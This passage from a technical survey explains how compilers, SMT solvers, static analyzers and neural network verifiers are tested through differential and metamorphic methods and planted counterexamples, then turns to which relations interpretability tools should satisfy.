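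### When solvers disagree

Maltsis and Winterer also tested Z3 and cvc5, two leading SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. These solvers work on logical formulas that may involve integers, strings and other kinds of data as well as true-or-false variables. Many program verifiers rely on them, so a wrong answer from a solver can lead to a wrong verdict about a program.

If one solver returns "satisfiable" and another "unsatisfiable" for the same formula, at least one is wrong. The tester can check the first solver's model, which is its assignment of values to the variables, instead of taking a vote among solvers. For the formula "x > 3 and x² = 25", the model x = 5 makes both parts true, so the solver that returned "unsatisfiable" is wrong.

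Now suppose the model is x = −5. The first solver has a bug, because −5 is not greater than 3. This doesn't show that the second solver is correct, since x = 5 still satisfies the formula. A valid model shows which solver is right, but an invalid one shows only that the solver that produced it has a bug. Two correct solvers may also return different models for the same formula, so the tester should check each model separately instead of comparing them.

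Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) used this method on Z3 and cvc5 in *Once4All*. When language models write test formulas directly, about half are invalid, and every new formula takes another query. Sun and colleagues instead had GPT-4 read the solvers' documentation and write small programs that generate pieces of formulas. They ran 20 samples from each program through the solvers, and GPT-4 used any error messages to correct the program, for up to ten rounds. Their tool, Once4All, then took formulas that had triggered bugs in the past, removed parts of them and filled the gaps with newly generated pieces.

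About ten million tests produced 727 failing formulas. After removing duplicates, Sun and colleagues reported 45 bugs. Two of these reports still turned out to be duplicates. Developers confirmed the other 43 and fixed 40 of them. Three of the bugs had been in Z3 for more than six years.

Of the 45 reports, 35 concerned crashes and six concerned invalid models. Only four were cases where one solver returned "satisfiable" and the other "unsatisfiable". These four are arguably the most serious, because a verifier could have used the wrong answer without anyone noticing. Some features exist in only one solver, so Sun and colleagues tested them by comparing different versions of that solver, which can't reveal a mistake that has been there from the start.

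If both solvers return "unsatisfiable", there is no mismatch to investigate and no model to check. A machine-checked proof would confirm the answer even if the solver is unreliable, as long as the checker works and the proof is about the right formula. But such proofs are hard to produce. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a solver written entirely by an AI agent, which solves nearly as many standard problems as Z3 and cvc5 in the one theory it covers. The most difficult part was producing proofs that Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, would accept. The agent needed a lot of human guidance to do this, and the solver still fails to produce acceptable proofs for some problems.

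## Testing compilers, solvers and program analyzers with meaning-preserving changes

Comparing two solvers misses a bug when both give the same wrong answer, and some tools have no counterpart to compare them with. A tester can check a single tool by changing its input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and running the tool again. Suitable changes are hard to find. Renaming a variable preserves a program's meaning but rarely affects how a compiler translates it. Bigger changes may alter the meaning by accident, and no algorithm can always tell whether two programs behave alike.

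### Equivalence modulo inputs

*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) avoids this problem by requiring two programs, P and Q, to agree only on a set of inputs I. The programs are equivalent modulo I if P(i) = Q(i) for every input i in I. Such pairs are easy to produce because code that doesn't run on a given input can't affect the output for that input.

Take a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n and resets the total whenever it exceeds 100:

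```
1  read n
2  total = 0
3  for i from 1 to n:
4      total = total + i
5      if total > 100:
6          total = 0
7  print total
```

A test with the input 4 goes as follows:

1. Compile the program without optimization, run it on 4, and record the output and which lines ran. The total goes from 1 to 3, 6 and 10, so the program prints 10 and line 6 never runs.
2. Delete line 6, or change it, to make a variant.
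3. Compile the variant at each optimization level.
4. Run each compiled version on 4. If any of them prints something other than 10, the compiler has a bug.

The original and the variant are different programs, since on the input 14 the original prints 0 and the variant prints 105. The compiler has no information about which input the tester will use, so it has to produce code that works for every input. Deleting line 6 can change which optimizations apply. Without the reset, the loop only adds, so a compiler can replace it with the formula n(n + 1)/2. If the compiler got that formula wrong, the variant would probably print a wrong number. The original would still print 10, because the reset prevents the compiler from using the formula.

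Deleting code that doesn't run also can't introduce undefined behavior on the tested input, so as long as the original program is valid, the tester doesn't need Csmith's elaborate precautions against it. Le and colleagues' tool, Orion, has about 1,500 lines of code, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 for Csmith.

Orion found a bug in the Clang compiler that the developer who fixed it called "very, very concerning". Orion started with a small program from GCC's own test suite that all the tested compilers handled correctly. The program stores numbers in three-byte records and passes them to a function that aborts if any is wrong. None is wrong, so the abort commands never run, and Orion deleted some of them. This made the function short enough for Clang to copy it into the main program, where two optimizations conflicted. One apparently merged the reading of a record into a single four-byte operation.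 The other treated that operation as undefined behavior, because it went past the end of the record, and left out instructions that should have filled the record in.

In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 bug reports for GCC and LLVM (the project that includes Clang). Developers confirmed 147 as separate bugs and had fixed 110 by March 2014. Of the 147, 95 (nearly two-thirds) were wrong-code bugs, 33 were crashes, and 19 made the compiler hang or run very slowly. By comparison, about a third of the bugs Csmith had found in the same two compilers were wrong-code bugs.

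Still, Orion depended heavily on Csmith. All but four of the 195 reports came from variants of Csmith-generated programs. The original programs triggered no bugs, so the deletions were clearly necessary, but random programs gave Orion much more to delete because, on average, 1,327 of their 4,590 lines didn't run. Le and colleagues also tried Orion on real software and found many mismatches, but could reduce only one to a reportable size. But other people later reported that at least one bug found with a random program had made GCC miscompile a video player.

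Le and colleagues describe their method as differential testing, with variants of a program taking the place of separate compilers. Regehr, in *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*, connects it to metamorphic testing, which fits the definitions used here because a single compiler processes two related inputs. In later work, Sun, Le and Su also change code that runs (*Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*), and Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to software for programming quantum computers (*QEMI*).

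The method can't detect an error that affects the original and the variant equally. Ubuntu's faulty copy of GCC, for example, would probably have evaluated "1 is greater than 255" as true in every variant too.

### Fusing two formulas into one

To test solvers, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, construct new formulas in such a way that the right answer is known in advance, even when it is "unsatisfiable". They start with two formulas that are both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable and have no variables in common. Here are two satisfiable ones:

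- x > 0 and x > 1
- y < 0 and y < 1

Now introduce a new variable z that stands for x + y. Then x equals z − y, and y equals z − x. Replacing one x and one y accordingly and joining the formulas with "and" gives:

x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

This formula must also be satisfiable. Given any solution of the first formula, such as x = 2, and any solution of the second, such as y = −1, we can set z to their sum, which is 1 here. Then z − y is 2 and z − x is −1, so all four parts are true. A solver that returns "unsatisfiable" has a bug.

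Unsatisfiable formulas need an extra step. "x > 0 and x < 0" has no solution, but if the second x becomes z − y, then x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 is a solution, because nothing forces z to equal x + y. Winterer and colleagues therefore join two unsatisfiable formulas with "or" and add the condition z = x + y. Then z − y always equals x, so any solution of the fused formula would also solve one of the original formulas, which is impossible.

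Winterer and colleagues tested Z3 and CVC4 (the predecessor of cvc5) for four months with their tool YinYang, which generated about 800 million formulas. Developers confirmed 45 bugs and fixed 41. In 29 of the 45, the solver gave a wrong answer instead of crashing or running slowly. Replacing variables seems to be essential. When Winterer and colleagues joined the original formulas behind 50 of the reported bugs with "and" or "or" without replacing variables, they could reproduce only five of the bugs.

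In one case, Z3 and CVC4 both returned "satisfiable" for a fused formula about strings that was actually unsatisfiable. Comparing their answers would have shown no mismatch. (Checking their models might have exposed the error, provided the checker didn't make the same mistake. CVC4's bug came from mishandling the conversion of an empty string to a number.)

However, the method isn't fully independent of a second solver. It requires knowing whether the original formulas are satisfiable, which Winterer and colleagues determined by running Z3 on all 75,097 of them and cross-checking with CVC4. If both solvers had been wrong about an original formula, YinYang could have reported a correct answer as a bug. The tool's manual, yinyang's *Fusion*, says fusion can work with a single solver but recommends another program, opfuzz, to users with several suitable solvers. Opfuzz changes the operators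 in a formula and compares the solvers' answers.

### When simpler formulas take longer to solve

Metamorphic relations can also apply to a tool's speed. There is no correct solving time to compare with, and a second solver is a poor basis for comparison because it may use entirely different algorithms. Abbasi and Darulova (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers*, therefore compare each solver with itself. They simplify a formula about floating-point numbers (the format in which computers usually store fractions) without changing its meaning, and expect the solver to take no longer on the simplified formula than on the original.

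One of their formulas came from a Java program verifier that had to show that scaling a rectangle never produces an invalid or infinite number. The formula contained multiplications by zero, which have a known result as long as the other number is finite. Replacing them with that result made Z3 22% faster and cvc5 7% faster, but it made two other solvers slower, MathSAT by 28% and Bitwuzla by 40%.

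Abbasi and Darulova drew on 51 such simplifications, applied at most two to each formula, and timed each solver five times on the original and five times on the simplified version. Simplifying caused slowdowns for about half of the formulas derived from real programs. The largest slowdown was a factor of 33.4 for Z3, compared with 5.6 for MathSAT, 4.5 for cvc5 and 1.8 for Bitwuzla. In seven cases, Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" for the original formula but ran out of time on the simpler one. Randomly generated formulas revealed almost no such problems, mainly because most were too easy to solve.

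This relation is weaker than the ones above. If a solver returns different answers to two equivalent formulas, one answer must be wrong, but a correct solver can be slower on a shorter formula. A slowdown therefore suggests a problem but doesn't prove one. Abbasi and Darulova traced one slowdown in cvc5 to a simplification that changed only some copies of a repeated expression. cvc5 had to translate the expression only once in the original formula, but after the simplification it translated the changed and unchanged copies separately. Its developers confirmed this explanation, and a later update removed the slowdown.

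### Debuggers and static analyzers

Compilers and solvers are useful comparisons for interpretability tools, but debuggers and static analyzers are closer because they produce reports about a program for people to read. A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and look at the values of its variables. A faulty debugger might show an incorrect value or wrongly suggest that a line never runs.

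A debugger test needs a program and a series of actions, such as setting a breakpoint and stepping to the next line. *Interactive Metamorphic Testing of Debuggers* (Tolksdorf, Lehmann and Pradel, 2019) presents a method that changes the program, the actions or both, and checks that the debugger's behavior differs only in the ways it should. For example, adding a breakpoint shouldn't change the order in which the program's lines run. The method chooses each change and works out its expected effect while the program is running. It found eight new bugs in the Chromium browser's debugger, all confirmed by the developers. The true-positive rate was 51%, so about half of its warnings were false alarms.

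A static analyzer reads a program without running it and warns about likely flaws. It usually contains hundreds of rules, each for one kind of flaw. Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Detecting Annotation-Induced Faults of Static Analyzers*, studied how six analyzers for the Java language handle annotations, which are labels beginning with "@" that programmers attach to parts of their code. Some annotations are little more than comments, while others cause extra code to be inserted when the program is compiled. Their tool, AnnaTester, uses three relations, all of which require the analyzer to give the same warnings before and after a change:

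| Change to the program | Violations | Distinct faults | Faults fixed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace annotations with the code they stand for | 258 | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Add an annotation that has no effect | 52 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Swap an annotation for an equivalent one | 123 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 433 | 43 | 20 | 8 |

The first relation exposed a fault in the analyzer SonarQube. The annotation @Cleanup inserts code that closes a file after use, but SonarQube did not account for this and warned that the file stayed open. The second relation exposed a crash in another analyzer, PMD, caused by a meaningless annotation in an unusual place. The third revealed that PMD recognized the @Inject annotation from one software library but not the equivalent @Inject from another, so it wrongly reported a piece of code as unnecessary.

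All eight false alarms came from the first relation. In one case, AnnaTester replaced the annotation @NoArgsConstructor with the short piece of code it stands for, and PMD issued a new warning because it flags that code as unnecessary when it is written out. The two programs behave identically, but this PMD rule checks how a program is written, so the new warning was correct. A tester has to know which properties of the input a report is supposed to describe before requiring the report to stay the same.

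### Comparing the two methods

Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, give some evidence on how metamorphic and differential testing compare. They first studied 350 false negatives and false positives that the developers of the analyzers PMD, SonarQube and SpotBugs had already fixed. From the patterns they found, they designed small changes that should not affect an analyzer's warnings, such as replacing "false" with "false or false", or explicitly marking a variable as belonging to the current object. They applied these changes to the analyzers' own test programs, over 5,500 in all.

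This exposed 14 new wrong verdicts, 13 of them in PMD. In 12 cases an analyzer missed a flaw, and in the other two it gave an unjustified warning. Developers had confirmed 11 of the 14 and fixed nine when the study appeared. One PMD rule checks for loops whose condition is just "true" or "false", and it missed a loop after the condition changed from "false" to "false or false".

According to Cui and colleagues, differential testing could not have found 10 of the 14, because the rules concerned had no counterpart in another analyzer. By the count they use, PMD has 304 rules and SonarQube has 545, but only 74 match, so comparing the two can test about 24% of PMD's rules and 14% of SonarQube's.

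The figure of 10 out of 14 shows that metamorphic testing can find faults that differential testing can't, but not that it is the better method overall. Cui and colleagues inferred the figure from the missing rules and didn't run a differential test on the same programs. They also started with faults that metamorphic testing had found, so the figure leaves out any that only differential testing would find. An earlier differential study of static analyzers found 46 wrong verdicts, and nobody has reported how many of those the new changes would have exposed.

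Results also depend heavily on which changes a tester makes. Cui and colleagues estimate that an earlier metamorphic tester, with 13 kinds of change, would have found only one of their 14 faults. Language models make it easier to try more programs. *STAAGENT* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had models read the description of each rule, write a program with the flaw it describes, and then write equivalent variants. Models also wrote code that had to trigger the flaw by running the program, to guard against test programs that don't contain it. The paper reports 64 faulty rules in five analyzers, but when it appeared, developers had confirmed only five of these and fixed two of the five.

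If an analyzer misses a flaw in the original program and every variant, its reports all agree and a metamorphic test finds nothing. A second analyzer with a matching rule could reveal the mistake. If no such analyzer exists, testers may be able to check the first analyzer's claims by running the program. Ferreiro, Casso and colleagues (2025) do this in *Checkification* with CiaoPP, an analyzer that reports properties such as "this variable always holds a list at this point". They turn each reported property into a check inside the program and run the program on random inputs. If a check fails, either the analyzer's claim was false or the check is faulty. A faulty check is less likely because checking a property is usually simpler than inferring it.

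This method found many bugs in CiaoPP, including some in its more mature parts. It works only when the properties the analyzer reports can be checked at run time, and it detects false properties but not missing ones, so an analyzer that reported no properties would pass.

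## Testing neural network verifiers with planted counterexamples

Ferreiro and colleagues could expose CiaoPP's false claims by running programs on random inputs. This rarely works for a neural network verifier, because a false claim may fail on only a tiny fraction of the inputs it covers. Researchers have therefore trained networks with a known, hidden counterexample, so any verifier that reports "verified" must be wrong.

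### What a verifier claims

A verifier takes a network, a region C of inputs, and a property of the output, written h(x) > 0. The verdict "verified" means that h(x) > 0 for every x in C. A counterexample is an x in C for which h(x) ≤ 0.

In the most common task, the network classifies images. C contains every image that differs from a given image by at most ε in each pixel, and h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If h(x) is positive, the network classifies x correctly.

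To cover every input in C at once, verifiers calculate bounds on the output. Take a network with one input that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The task is to show that the output stays above −0.5 for all x from 0 to 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. This is too loose to prove the property. But the verifier can split the region in half:

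- For x from 0 to 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, so the output is at least 0.
- For x from 1 to 2, the first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output is again at least 0.

Together, the two halves prove the property. Splitting a problem until the bounds are tight enough is called branch and bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers have converged on this method, using more sophisticated bounds than these. The method is sound in theory, but a bug that makes a bound too narrow or skips part of the region can lead to a false "verified" result.

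### When nobody can refute a verdict

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organizers run all the tools on the same tasks and award 10 points for a correct answer, −150 for an incorrect one, and 0 for "unknown" or a timeout. They don't know the correct answer for most tasks, so they compare the tools' answers. If one tool reports "verified" and another reports a counterexample, the tool that reported the counterexample must show that it is valid.

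A "verified" verdict counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On hard tasks there may be no such tool, so an unsound verifier can earn points for proofs that no sound verifier can find.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 case in which the verifier Marabou reported "verified" for 100% of the tasks in a benchmark on vision transformers, which are transformers that process images. This result turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The benchmark's designers had filtered out tasks for which they could easily find a counterexample, and no participant refuted any of the rest. In the 2025 competition, the best tool verified only 125 of the 200 tasks. The benchmark's description now warns that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

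### Settling a disagreement

When two verifiers disagree, one has reported a counterexample, which a tester can check much like a solver's model. Elsaleh and Katz (2023), in *DelBugV*, give a small example of a network that takes one number and whose output must not lie between 5 and 10 when its input does. A verifier reports the input 5 as a counterexample. Running the network on 5 gives 5, so the counterexample is valid, and a verifier that reported "verified" has a bug. If the output had been 12, the bug would have been in the verifier that reported the counterexample.

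Elsaleh and Katz then treat the other verifier as the reference. This is only a working assumption after an invalid counterexample, because one verifier's error does not prove the other correct. The same is true when a solver returns an invalid model.

The tool DelBugV shrinks the network to help developers find a verifier's bug. For any input, each ReLU either passes its value through unchanged or outputs zero. DelBugV picks a layer and fixes each ReLU in it to do whatever it does on the reported counterexample. The layer is then linear and can be merged with the next one. The output for the counterexample stays the same, though outputs for other inputs may change. DelBugV keeps a simplification if the verifiers still disagree, or if the faulty one still returns an invalid counterexample.

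Elsaleh and Katz tried this on four verifiers that had apparently made errors in the 2021 competition, and it reduced the networks by 96.8% on average. As a network is simplified, the reference verifier could become the one with the wrong answer. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely because each simplification is local, but suggest using several reference verifiers as a precaution.

DelBugV needs a disagreement between verifiers or an invalid counterexample to start from. Marabou's vision transformer results in 2023 had neither, so DelBugV would not have helped with them.

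### Hiding a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark SoundnessBench to test a verifier without relying on other verifiers. They chose an input and trained a network to misclassify it.

The counterexample also has to be hard to find, or the test may never reach the code that calculates bounds. Verifiers often begin with a quick attack, a search that starts from random points in the region and repeatedly adjusts them to lower h(x). If the attack finds a counterexample, the verifier reports it and stops before calculating any bounds.

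The training therefore has two goals. For a planted input x\*, with correct class y and chosen wrong class t, the first goal is to minimize

max{0, f_y(x\*) − f_t(x\*) + λ},

where f_y and f_t are the network's scores for the two classes and λ is 0.01. This expression reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training doesn't push the lead any further. A large lead would make the counterexample easier to find. In an experiment with four settings, an average of at most 1.2 out of 10 planted counterexamples stayed hidden without this limit, and at least 5.8 with it.

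The second goal is for the network to classify every other input in the region correctly. In each round of training, an attack searches for misclassified inputs, and the network learns to classify them correctly. This training conflicts with the first goal, and correcting the latest inputs tends to undo earlier corrections. Zhou and colleagues solved this by training on the attack's results from the last 300 rounds together. When they used only the latest round's results, no planted counterexample stayed hidden.

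Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks, most of them convolutional networks (a type common in image processing), and planted 10 counterexamples in each. The training data were random numbers with random labels, since a test of soundness doesn't need realistic images. All 260 planted inputs were misclassified, as intended. The researchers then ran much stronger attacks and kept the 206 counterexamples that these attacks failed to find. In two networks they examined more closely, changing each number in a planted input by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the correct class. The regions, by comparison, were 0.4 and 1 wide in each direction.

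The benchmark also contains 260 ordinary tasks with no planted counterexample. Without them, developers would know that "verified" is never the right answer, and a tool could pass by never returning it. Nobody knows the right answers to these tasks, but they show how often a tool returns "verified".

### The false verdicts

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes that split the problem differently.

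| Verifier | False "verified" verdicts | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 in one mode, 7 in the other | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 in one mode, 4 in the other | Average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 | Vision transformers (19), a network with tanh activations (10) |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The clean results for PyRAT and Marabou 2024 are weaker evidence than they look. Neither tool supports vision transformers, and neither verified any of the ordinary tasks with average pooling, so they had little chance to return a false verdict on the networks that caused problems for the other tools. Marabou 2023, by contrast, also verified all the ordinary vision transformer tasks, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT verified none. Marabou's developers suspect a bug in how the 2023 version interacts with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, but the exact cause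 is still unknown.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both calculate bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. An average pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of the values in each window. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. With six values in a row and a window three wide, this gives two averages, one for values 1–3 and one for values 4–6. But if the window moves by one value at a time, there are four averages, because the windows overlap. For networks where the assumption was false, auto_LiRPA gave no warning and produced unsound bounds. Comparing the two verifiers with each other could easily have missed this, since in one pair of modes they returned "verified" for exactly the same hidden counterexamples. The library's developers used the benchmark's test cases to fix the fault, and both verifiers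 have adopted the fix.

Zhou and colleagues inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, then ran the buggy verifiers on four of the networks to see how serious a bug must be for the benchmark to reveal it. One bug shrank the input region and the bounds inside the network by a fixed percentage. It produced no false verdict until the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. Another bug made the verifier skip a random share of the pieces each time it split the problem, and went unnoticed until that share reached 38% to 45%.

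Zhou and colleagues present these results as evidence that the benchmark works, but the results also show that it can miss quite large errors. The planted inputs lie at the very edge of the region, so shrinking it by just over 2% excludes them. Once they are excluded, the damaged verifier could in principle return a false "verified" verdict for the original region, but presumably its bounds were still too loose to complete a proof within the 100-second time limit. A verifier that seldom finishes its proofs can be badly unsound without returning many false verdicts.

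### Planted answers in the competitions

VNN-COMP 2025 included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 tasks, each with a counterexample. The organizers scored the results in two ways because they had found that rounding can prevent a counterexample found on one machine from reproducing on another. Under exact scoring, a counterexample was valid only if the output violated the property when the organizers reran the network, while tolerant scoring allowed the output to fall short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶.

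| Verifier | Counterexamples reported | False "verified" verdicts | Points, exact | Points, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

Under exact scoring, all of CORA's points came from verdicts that contradicted the benchmark's known answers. The auto_LiRPA fault can't explain these verdicts, because the 2025 version had no average pooling. The benchmark's designers write that a "verified" verdict "likely" indicates a bug. Some caution is reasonable, since rounding can decide whether an input so close to the boundary counts as a counterexample. The organizers had the known answers but relied on the tools' counterexamples to decide which verdicts were correct, and they plan to explore using known answers in future competitions.

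α,β-CROWN's perfect score is also hard to interpret. Its own team proposed the benchmark, and if it found the counterexamples with a better attack, the tasks hardly tested its bounds. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks whenever a new attack can find the planted inputs. The 2025 version also had no ordinary tasks, so a tool that never returned "verified" would have avoided every penalty.

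The choice of scoring affected results on other benchmarks too. On one set of 200 image tasks, the verifier NNV reported "verified" 190 times and came first under exact scoring. Under tolerant scoring, other tools' counterexamples refuted 19 of those verdicts, and NNV came last. The refuted verdicts may be due to one of NNV's methods, which offers only probabilistic guarantees.

Another benchmark in the competition, SAT ReLU, has 100 tasks with planted answers. Each task turns a logical formula into a network whose inputs represent the formula's variables, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 tasks correctly. But NeuralSAT and CORA failed badly on a different benchmark with known answers, so passing a single planted test is limited evidence of soundness.

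Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that the organizers changed the rules again because tolerance can turn a property that holds into one that fails, so that two contradictory answers both count as correct. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the specified input region. If its output falls short of violating the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the organizers no longer use it to penalize a "verified" verdict. This protects sound verifiers from unfair penalties, but it also makes planted counterexamples with very small margins less likely to expose an unsound verifier.

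The 2026 version of SoundnessBench has 60 tasks on two networks, and only some of them contain planted counterexamples. Across all benchmarks in the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result, meaning either an invalid counterexample or a false "verified" verdict. A new tool called Agate had the most, 955, and its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, and α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each.

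Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It had no incorrect results, and 1,947 of its answers were "verified". The lack of incorrect results means only that no competitor produced a valid counterexample to any of those verdicts. The same was true of Marabou's verdicts on the vision transformer tasks in 2023.

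## Which relations an interpretability tool should satisfy

A verifier's result has an exact meaning, so a tester can work out what would contradict it. The output of an interpretability tool rarely has such an exact meaning, so the tester first has to establish what the tool is meant to measure and then derive each relation from that.

### Three kinds of claim

Some reports concern only which output the network gives for each input (its input-output function). Attributing the answer "Paris" to the word "France" is usually a claim of this kind.

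Other reports describe what information a layer contains. Researchers often test for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts it from the layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but later layers may not use it.

Circuits are claims about the mechanism, the steps by which the network computes its output and the components that carry them out.

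Researchers often blur these claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for instance when a paper called a circuit that affects a behavior "the" circuit for it. So a tester may have to ask a tool's builder what the tool's reports mean before choosing a relation.

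### Two ways to compute a maximum

Suppose network A computes x + ReLU(y − x) and network B computes y + ReLU(x − y). Both output the larger of x and y. For x = 3 and y = 1, A computes 3 + 0 and B computes 1 + 2.

A tool's report on the function should be the same for networks A and B. For example, near this input, raising x slightly raises the output by the same amount, and changing y slightly does not change the output. If a tool reports this for A but not for B, it is wrong about B.

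A report on the mechanism should differ between the two networks. A starts with x and adds any amount by which y exceeds it, so its ReLU outputs zero on this input. B starts with y and adds its ReLU's output, which is 2. A tool that reports the same steps for both networks is wrong about at least one.

The layers also contain different information. Suppose A's middle layer holds x and ReLU(y − x). When x is 3, the layer holds 3 and 0 whether y is 1 or 2, so nobody could recover y from it. B's middle layer holds a copy of y, so a probe could read y directly.

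How far two mechanism reports should differ depends on their level of detail. "Outputs the larger number" fits both networks, but it describes only the function they compute. A record of every arithmetic step the network performs on an input is the other extreme. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has such an explanation, which is true but not very illuminating. Most tools are meant to produce something in between, and their builders have to specify which differences count.

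The table applies the same reasoning to other changes.

| Change | Report on the function | Report on the information in a layer | Report on the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber the neurons in a layer | Same | Same | Matching change: the same steps under new numbers |
| Add a neuron whose output nothing uses | Same | Free to differ | Same |
| Switch to a network that computes the same function by different steps | Same | Free to differ | Should differ |
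| Shift the input of a network whose output ignores shifts | Matching change: attributions shift too | Same, if the layer's activations ignore the shift or follow it | Matching change, if every layer ignores the shift or follows it |
| Retrain from a different random start | Free to differ | Free to differ | Free to differ |

The second row distinguishes the information a network contains from the mechanism it uses to compute its output. If someone adds an unused neuron that stores y to A's middle layer, a probe will correctly find y there, though A still computes its output exactly as before. The last row is included because two trained networks can agree on a whole test set without computing the same function.

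### Implementation invariance

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned the requirement for functions into an axiom called implementation invariance. If two networks give equal outputs on all inputs, an attribution method must give them identical attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, a definition that doesn't mention anything between the two. Training can also produce different weights for the same function, depending on the random initialization, and an explanation shouldn't depend on that.

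Gradients satisfy the axiom because they measure how fast the output changes with each input, which depends only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues built their method, integrated gradients, from them. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by how much that feature changed between the two.

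Another method, DeepLIFT, violates the axiom. It compares the activations on the actual input with those on a baseline and passes credit backward in proportion to the changes. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks as a counterexample:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the two networks' outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is less than 1, and then both networks output 0. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). From baseline to input, the value entering the first network's outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves the credit, giving 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂. In the second network, both the value and the output rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT gives 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

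The choice of test networks matters. With the same input and baseline, DeepLIFT credits 3 to x and 0 to y in both of the maximum networks above, so a tester who tried only those two networks would have found no difference in attribution.

Two attribution methods can satisfy the axiom and still give different results, with neither clearly wrong. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can change from their baseline values, gives each number half. Both methods depend only on the function, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". A mismatch between two attribution methods is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than a mismatch between two compilers.

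### When implementation invariance is the wrong demand

Implementation invariance is the wrong requirement for a tool meant to report mechanisms, because a tool that satisfies it can't distinguish between two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks, one with loops and the other a simple chain, whose outputs follow the same probabilities at a fixed delay after the input. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the networks apart, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

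He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked in each network for the smallest set of units that carries the answer, meaning that replacing its activations with those from another input nearly always makes the network give the other input's answer. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

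The dispute is harder to settle for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass credit backward through the network by fixed rules to produce a map of the input. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes adding a layer with two new neurons whose contributions cancel out, which leaves the function unchanged but can change the LRP map drastically. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) notes that such methods explain how messages pass through the network, so they depend on its structure by design. It recommends first rewriting the network in a standard form, for example by merging consecutive linear operations.

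Whether the changed map is a fault depends on what the map is supposed to show. If a doctor reads an LRP map as showing which parts of a scan the diagnosis depends on, that is a claim about the function, so the violation is a fault. The builder can reply that the map describes only how signals pass through this particular network, but then the doctor shouldn't use it to judge what the diagnosis depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues state that attribution aims to understand input-output behavior, and their axiom seems right for that aim.

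### Networks with built-in symmetries

Some networks are built so that certain changes to the input can't affect the output. One that classifies heart recordings, for instance, may ignore where in the heartbeat the recording starts. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, use such networks to test explanations. Let G be the set of changes that the network ignores, e(x) the explanation for input x, and s a measure of similarity. They define two scores:

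- Invariance = the average of s(e(gx), e(x)) over all g in G
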